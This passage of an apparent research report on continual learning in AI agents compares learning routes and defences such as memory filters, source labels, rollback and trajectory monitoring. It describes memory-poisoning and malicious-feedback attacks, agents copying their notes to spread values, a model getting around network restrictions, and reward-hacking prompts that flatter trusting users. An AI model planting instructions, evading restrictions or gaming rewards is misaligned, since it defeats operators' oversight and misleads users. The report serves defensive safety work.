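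The new belief had large effects when the subject came up, but it didn't change the model's behaviour in general. The model also didn't form this belief by reflection, and the author ran each scenario only five times.

In one part of the experiment, text in the prompt influenced the model at least as much as training did. The author asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained one did in 38% of its answers. An untrained model with a summary of the consortium's finding in its prompt sided with the AI even more often. But an operator can leave the summary out of the prompt for unrelated tasks, whereas a trained belief is always present. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* reports that, in three families of models, facts learned through training can surface in unrelated contexts.

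### Values that spread between agents

Today, one copy of a model can influence others mainly through people. Subramani and colleagues cite chatbot personas that persuaded users to share prompts which recreated the same persona in other chats. Agents that share memory or weight updates could influence each other without human help.

Alex Mallen, who writes about AI safety, argues that this process favours dangerous values. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later agents, while one that only wants to finish today's import does not. Even if such values were rare at first, they could become common in a shared store. But agents with good initial training might ignore or report a note that urged them to change their aims. The argument also assumes that some agent acquires long-term aims.

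A bad change can spread most through online updates to shared weights and through large shared memories. It can spread somewhat through periodic retraining, because one model's outputs become training data for the next, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Filtering that data may not stop every trait, since a model can pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, according to research cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). Private adapters and single sessions confine a bad change to one customer.

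Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because it is much easier to copy. An agent's notes take up far less than a gigabyte, whereas a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB and is closely guarded by its developers. An agent with internet access could copy the files that define its personality and lessons to another computer, then start a new agent there with any model it could obtain. An adapter is also small, but it is useless without its base model. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about unreadable memories shared by many agents, because people who found copied notes could recognise them.

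### Knowledge the developer left out

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data without text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering worked better on larger models. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

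Filtering training data only keeps information out of a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use the filtered information when it appeared in their context, which means that long context and retrieval memory can bypass the filter immediately. Both are limited by how much unfamiliar material a model can understand from its context.

Weight updates would fill the gap more slowly but could fill it more completely. An agent that reads 2 million tokens a day would need 150 days to read 300 million, even if it read nothing else. If 150 such agents updated the same weights, they could do it in a day. Better learning methods might need far less text. Periodic retraining weakens the protection least, because the developer can filter the new data too.

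### Poisoned memories and feedback

When an agent can learn, one brief contact with an attacker can have lasting effects. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single malicious instruction in material that an agent read during its first task, then gave it more ordinary tasks. Depending on which of five memory systems it used, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. When the researchers tailored the instruction to each system, the range rose to between 30.1% and 71.0%.

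The instruction also spread into new entries in all five systems, so deleting the original entry would not always have removed it. The instruction was less effective, affecting at most 5.3% of later tasks, when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several domains.

Models differ greatly in how readily they store false memories. In tests reported in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories that attackers had hidden in documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 in the tests aimed at agents' actions. Once an agent retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Stopping false memories before the agent saves them is therefore important, but *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing filters at that stage work much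 less well against anything subtler than directly corrupted entries.

Biased feedback can make misleading memories more harmful. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of correct and misleading records, then had a simulated user praise risky shortcuts and criticise safe but slower work. Over three rounds of tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 73.5% to 94.0%. Without the feedback it rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so the agent's own stored mistakes probably caused part of the increase.

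Poisoned feedback is more serious when many people share the same model weights. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only send prompts and rate the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. After training, the model chose a false piece of financial news over the truth in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total, so a large user base may offer less protection than it seems to.

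In free-form answers, false facts seldom appeared unless the researchers used thousands of malicious ratings. In a separate test with only 200 malicious ratings, however, an insecure coding habit appeared in 60% of answers. Commercial developers may have filters that this experiment didn't include.

An attacker could also spread a harmful lesson over many sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions that gradually weakens a model's refusals. When a customer orders fine-tuning today, the provider can check the whole dataset at once. An agent that learns continually would receive the examples one at a time, and each might pass the check on its own. Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety are already harder to filter out than openly harmful ones, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). With text memory, a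 filter can at least check what the agent saves.

### The routes compared

The ratings below are rough judgements based on whether updates are legible, bounded, shared and reversible. Retrieval memory has two rows because sharing it changes the risks so much.

| Route | Unselected experience | Persistent reflection | Spread between agents | Weakened data filtering | Tampering | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
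| Long context | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Legible, private, and gone when the session ends |
| Retrieval memory, private | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Legible and reversible, but easy to copy |
| Retrieval memory, shared | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | Legible, but one bad entry can reach many agents |
| Adapters | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Not legible, but private and removable as a whole |
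| Online weight updates | High | High | High | High | High | Shared, and by default neither legible nor bounded; going back also loses good lessons |
| Periodic retraining | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Shared, but the developer can select the data and test each version |

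## Which safety measures can be prepared before the route is known?

Safety teams can prepare several measures before they know how agents will learn. Change logs, preserved reference versions, tested rollback and a way to pause learning are useful whether an agent learns through notes or weights. Labeling each memory with its source is probably the most urgent of the measures that suit only one route, because agents already keep memories and nobody can reliably recover a memory's source once it is lost.

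### Checking what enters memory

An operator can protect a text memory by filtering entries before the agent saves them, by favouring trusted sources during retrieval, and by auditing the store after something goes wrong.

Filters work best on text that looks like an attack. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a filter that caught 83% of instructions hidden in other content but none of 360 plainly worded false memories, such as a note that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the user had 20. These false memories made up only 1.2% of the agent's memory store but cut its accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter can't detect a wrong number without something to check it against.

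Retrieval therefore has to provide some of the protection. The harness can rank memories by

score = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × trust

where trust depends on the source. At the system's original weights, trust could outweigh a similarity advantage of at most 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32 because the attacker had phrased them like the questions, so the ranking made no measurable difference. A larger w₂ raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a store where most of the untrusted content was harmless. But when the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, the ranking shut them all out and accuracy fell to 4%. The retailer would have this problem if its agent learned delivery dates from suppliers' emails. Karunanidhi suggests giving untrusted memories a limited share of the places in the context instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this.

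Source checks have done better against planted instructions. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), they cut the success rate of attacks from about 63% to 3%, though a forged source weakened the protection. An agent can also erase a source by accident if it summarises a web page and saves the summary, which then looks like the agent's own note (*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, 2026). The harness should therefore attach the source when the text first arrives and keep it attached through every later summary. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes scoring trust in the source and the content separately and using the lower score, so that a confident tone can't make up for a doubtful source.

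Auditing traces a harmful action back to the memories that caused it, which is the purpose of *MemAudit* (2026). An auditor could, for example, rerun a task without a suspect memory and check whether the agent still misbehaves.

These checks require little extra computation. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on five ordinary conversations. Together they increased token use by 4.5% with no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. However, the check at retrieval withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an auditor judged only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. The removals did little harm in this test, but they could matter if a missing memory was a warning.

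### Limiting changes to weights

An operator can limit an adapter's size by choosing a low rank, but this is weak protection, since a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning in Thinking Machines' tests. Limiting its strength is more direct. If ‖BA‖ is the largest factor by which the adapter can stretch an input x, then

‖BAx‖ ≤ ‖BA‖ × ‖x‖

so a cap on ‖BA‖ also caps the adapter's direct change to a layer's output. It doesn't cap the change in behaviour, because a small shift may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

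The operator therefore also needs to measure behaviour. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes sorting the response to each test request into outcomes such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Drift is the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. If, in a test of 1,000 requests, an updated agent declines 6 that it used to answer and answers 6 that it used to decline, the rate of declining stays the same but drift is 1.2%. A person can then read all 12 cases. Drift doesn't capture changes in the content of an answer, so the operator should score content separately. The operator should also compare each version with the original, because small changes can add up.

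For online updates, the developer can release each checkpoint to a few users first. If 1% of a million sessions use the new version, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions should appear about ten times before everyone gets the update. Somebody still has to notice the fault, as Jackson and colleagues did with Composer's excessive questions, and user reports will miss faults that users don't see.

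The developer can also repeat some character training before each release. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado preserved Llama's refusals when they trained it on three tasks in a row, which suggests that this could work, but an online loop could make well over a thousand updates a year.

A more ambitious idea is to check the mechanisms inside the model. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of sampling thousands of requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed, but current methods describe a fixed model and can't yet track its mechanisms reliably as it learns. The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from those that hold its safety behaviour.

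### Screening retraining data and testing long sessions

Before periodic retraining, a developer can remove sessions that contain dangerous knowledge, planted instructions or signs of cheating. It can also train two small models, one with a doubtful batch of data and one without, and compare them. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can keep specific knowledge out of a model's weights. Filtering out habits is harder, as OpenAI found when its correction for its models' habit of mentioning goblins came too late for GPT-5.5.

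Safety tests for long context need to begin after hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary work. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that long sessions can already weaken a model's refusals. Testers can build one long session, cache it, and start many copies from the cache, asking each a different question. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached text, reading a million-token session 1,000 times costs $200. But all 1,000 questions share one history, so testers also need many different sessions.

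The times below are rough judgements for a small team that starts with existing tools.

| Measure | Route | Who must build it | Time to build | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on new memories | Retrieval memory | Harness developers | Weeks | Miss plainly worded falsehoods |
| Source labels and audits | Retrieval memory | Harness developers, with customers | Months | Summaries can lose the source |
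| Limits on size and drift | Adapters | The company serving the adapter | Weeks for a test, a year or more for a sound limit | Nobody knows how much drift is safe |
| Staged release and rollback | Online updates | The model's developer | Months | Users don't notice every fault |
| Repeated character training | Online updates | The model's developer | About a year | Little evidence over many updates |
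| Data screening | Periodic retraining | The model's developer | Weeks to months | Harmless-looking data can carry bad habits |
| Tests over long sessions | Long context | Developers or outside evaluators | Months | Each session covers one history |

### Measures that help under any route

A change log should record what changed, when, and which experience caused it. This means keeping the old and new text for a note, and the training data, settings and test results for a weight update. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes such a log, in which every change to a memory creates a separate version and a record of who made the change. Customers can erase sensitive content from old versions without erasing that record. But Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, so a company that wants to investigate a fault from three months ago must have exported them.

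The log is more useful if the operator also keeps the version that evaluators tested. This is the original model with its original store of notes if the agent learns through notes, or a saved checkpoint if it learns through weight updates. A customer who rents a model can't preserve it alone, so providers would have to keep old versions available for comparison. Google, however, has moved customers to a newer model within two months.

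Operators also need to practise rollback. Deleting one bad entry may not be enough, because planted instructions can spread to other entries, as they did in the *MemoryDojo* experiments. Restoring the whole store from before the attack is safer, but it loses the good lessons learned since. If the entries have source labels, the operator can put back the ones from trusted sources. Anthropic has no single command for restoring a memory, so customers have to write the old text back themselves. A company with thousands of notes would want to write and test a script for this before an attack.

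Finally, someone must be able to stop the learning while the agent keeps working. With text memory, the operator can give new sessions read-only access to the store. With online updates, the developer can keep serving the last approved checkpoint. A serious alarm should probably pause learning automatically, since people can be slow to act. The OpenAI research model that got around its network restrictions kept training for about two hours after the alert.

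This is mostly ordinary engineering. Harness developers could add it to text memories within weeks, while the developer of a large model might need several months. The same tools would help with the other routes, since an operator can cut text from a long session or return to an earlier release.

### Testing where learning leads

A tested reference shows how an agent behaved at the start, but not what it will become. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying its trajectory, the path its abilities and tendencies take as it learns. They would do this in an elicitation sandbox, a controlled environment that works as follows:

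1. Evaluators start many copies of the agent and run each through a long series of sessions.
2. They supply the tasks themselves, including attacks, or use simulated users who react to what the agent does. In some runs the agent chooses its own next task.
3. The agent receives feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own reflection, and learns from it as it would in deployment.
4. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning, test the agent's abilities and tendencies, and then let it continue.
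5. They record the agent's state, the experiences that followed and the later test results.

Switching off learning in the fourth step also keeps the agent from learning to pass the tests.

The records then become training data for a monitor that uses the agent's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast how it will behave after the next session or many sessions later. For the retailer, the monitor might estimate a 10% chance that another month of refund complaints will make the agent ignore the refund policy. Its probabilities should match how often the predicted behavior occurs, and it should raise an alarm when an agent becomes hard to predict or the agent's inputs look like an attack.

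Pacchiardi and colleagues worry that small differences may grow until forecasts become useless, as they do in weather forecasting. If a difference doubles every k sessions, then after n sessions it has grown from δ₀ to

δₙ = δ₀ × 2^(n/k)

If the error in measuring an agent's state doubles every 10 sessions (k = 10), an error of 0.1% grows to 10% after about 66 sessions. Measuring the state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 33 sessions. Nobody knows whether real agents behave this way. Finding one pair of copies that diverge like this would show that it can happen, but testing could not rule it out, however many copies stayed similar.

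An agent's early experience may also determine which of several lasting habits it develops. If the retailer's agent starts with notes that favour quick refunds, it will retrieve them, act on them and write more like them. Another copy might develop a habit of checking the policy first. A sandbox could easily miss a rare bad habit. If one history in 1,000 leads to it, there is a 74% chance that none of 300 simulated histories will show it.

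Developers could reduce both problems by choosing agents that are easier to predict. Some update rules would bring copies with slightly different histories closer together over time. A developer could also stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period that monitors can forecast, or pause learning automatically when a monitor's confidence drops.

This is still a proposal. The closest existing example that Pacchiardi and colleagues give is a statistical model that predicts how a language model responds as evidence builds up in its context. Evaluators could start now with agents that keep notes, and might have a useful first sandbox within a year. Monitors for weight updates would take longer and need the developer's cooperation. The sandbox would be easier to reuse across routes than any particular monitor.

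### Learning through prompts instead of weights

Developers can also make some learning easier to check by storing it as text. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used the GEPA method to improve a model's prompt without changing its weights. In GEPA, a second model reads examples of the first model's work and the reward each received, then proposes a prompt that should score higher.

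They compared this with reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model got a higher reward for following it. In another, it got a higher reward for agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice before. In the third, the model had to criticise its own word puzzles, and could score higher by hiding their flaws.

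Most prompts that led to frequent cheating also described how to cheat. One contained instructions to confirm a trusting user's suspicions and dismiss a sceptical user's. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned cheating in their reasoning less consistently. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the cheating instructions from a prompt, the model generally cheated less and kept its legitimate improvements, whereas a bad habit is harder to remove from trained weights.

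The drawback is that on two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Some of the missing reward may have been for cheating, so the gap doesn't show how much useful ability a developer would give up. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2026) reports that the method can outperform reinforcement learning, so the gap probably depends on the task.

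Reading the prompts is also a limited safeguard. *PrefPO* reports that existing methods can produce prompts 14.7 times as long as the originals, which makes a bad instruction easier to miss. Optimisation can also make performance worse, as in *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), where GEPA started from a faulty prompt and lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.8% to 13.5%. If a model already cheats without being asked, the cheat may never appear in the optimised prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends testing behaviour after reading the prompt.

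An agent could learn some things through prompts and others through changes to its weights. The retailer might keep the rules for issuing refunds in a prompt and train an adapter to diagnose failed imports, a skill that is harder to put into words. Abbas and colleagues suggest putting new information into memory first and moving only stable patterns into weights, after testing. Harness developers could start now, because the optimisation tools already exist.

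### Choosing what to build first

Imagine a team that can build only one measure. A system for tracing memories is worth 10 if text memory becomes the main route and nothing otherwise. A general rollback system is worth 7 under any route. If text memory has a 60% chance, the expected values are

tracing: 0.6 × 10 = 6
rollback: 7

so the team should build the rollback system. Tracing would be the better choice only if the chance were above 70%.

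Lead time can reverse this ranking. If the team is sure to finish tracing in time but has only an 80% chance of finishing rollback, the expected value of rollback falls to 7 × 0.8 = 5.6, and tracing becomes the better choice.

The team could also wait for a better forecast. With a perfect one, it would build tracing if text memory was going to win and rollback otherwise, for an expected value of

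0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8

Real signs are less reliable. If a certain sign appears in 60% of the cases where text memory wins and 15% of the others, the team has a 42% chance of seeing it. Seeing it would raise the chance of text memory to 86% and the value of tracing to 8.6. Without it, the chance would fall to 41% and rollback would remain the better choice. Deciding after looking for the sign is therefore worth

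0.42 × 8.6 + 0.58 × 7 ≈ 7.7

compared with 7 for building rollback immediately. Waiting pays only if the delay costs less than about 9% of the measure's value. A measure that takes a year to build could easily lose more than that.

The example also undervalues tracing, because agents already use text memory and will probably keep using it alongside any weight updates. If tracing is worth 4 even when another route dominates, its expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, slightly more than that of rollback. These values are invented and the margin is small, but the reasoning favours starting source labels now. A team with enough people should build both, since source labels also make rollback easier.

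### Could safer designs speed up AI?

Some safety researchers want to go further and make text-based learning good enough that developers have less reason to update weights. Critics object that this would also make agents more capable sooner. Similarly, training on people's preferences made language models controllable enough to release to the public, but probably also sped up AI development. OpenAI's o1 helped establish models that reason in readable text, and may have had the same side effect.

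The usual reply is that developers are building agent memory for commercial reasons anyway, so safety researchers would speed up progress only a little and could still influence the design while tools and habits are forming. This argument is more convincing for source labels and rollback, which add little to what an agent can do, than for training models to write better notes, which could add a lot. Even a benchmark meant for safety can speed up progress if developers use it as a training target.

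The disagreement depends on whether the harm prevented by promoting text memory outweighs the harm from having less time to prepare. Suppose a project makes text memory 5 percentage points more likely to become the main route to continual learning, and that outcome would prevent 10 units of expected harm, so the project prevents 0.5 units. If each month of lost preparation adds 1 unit, the project does more good than harm only if it brings capable learning agents forward by less than about two weeks. Nobody can estimate such effects precisely, so researchers who work on improving text memory should have a specific reason to think that developers would otherwise choose a less legible mechanism.
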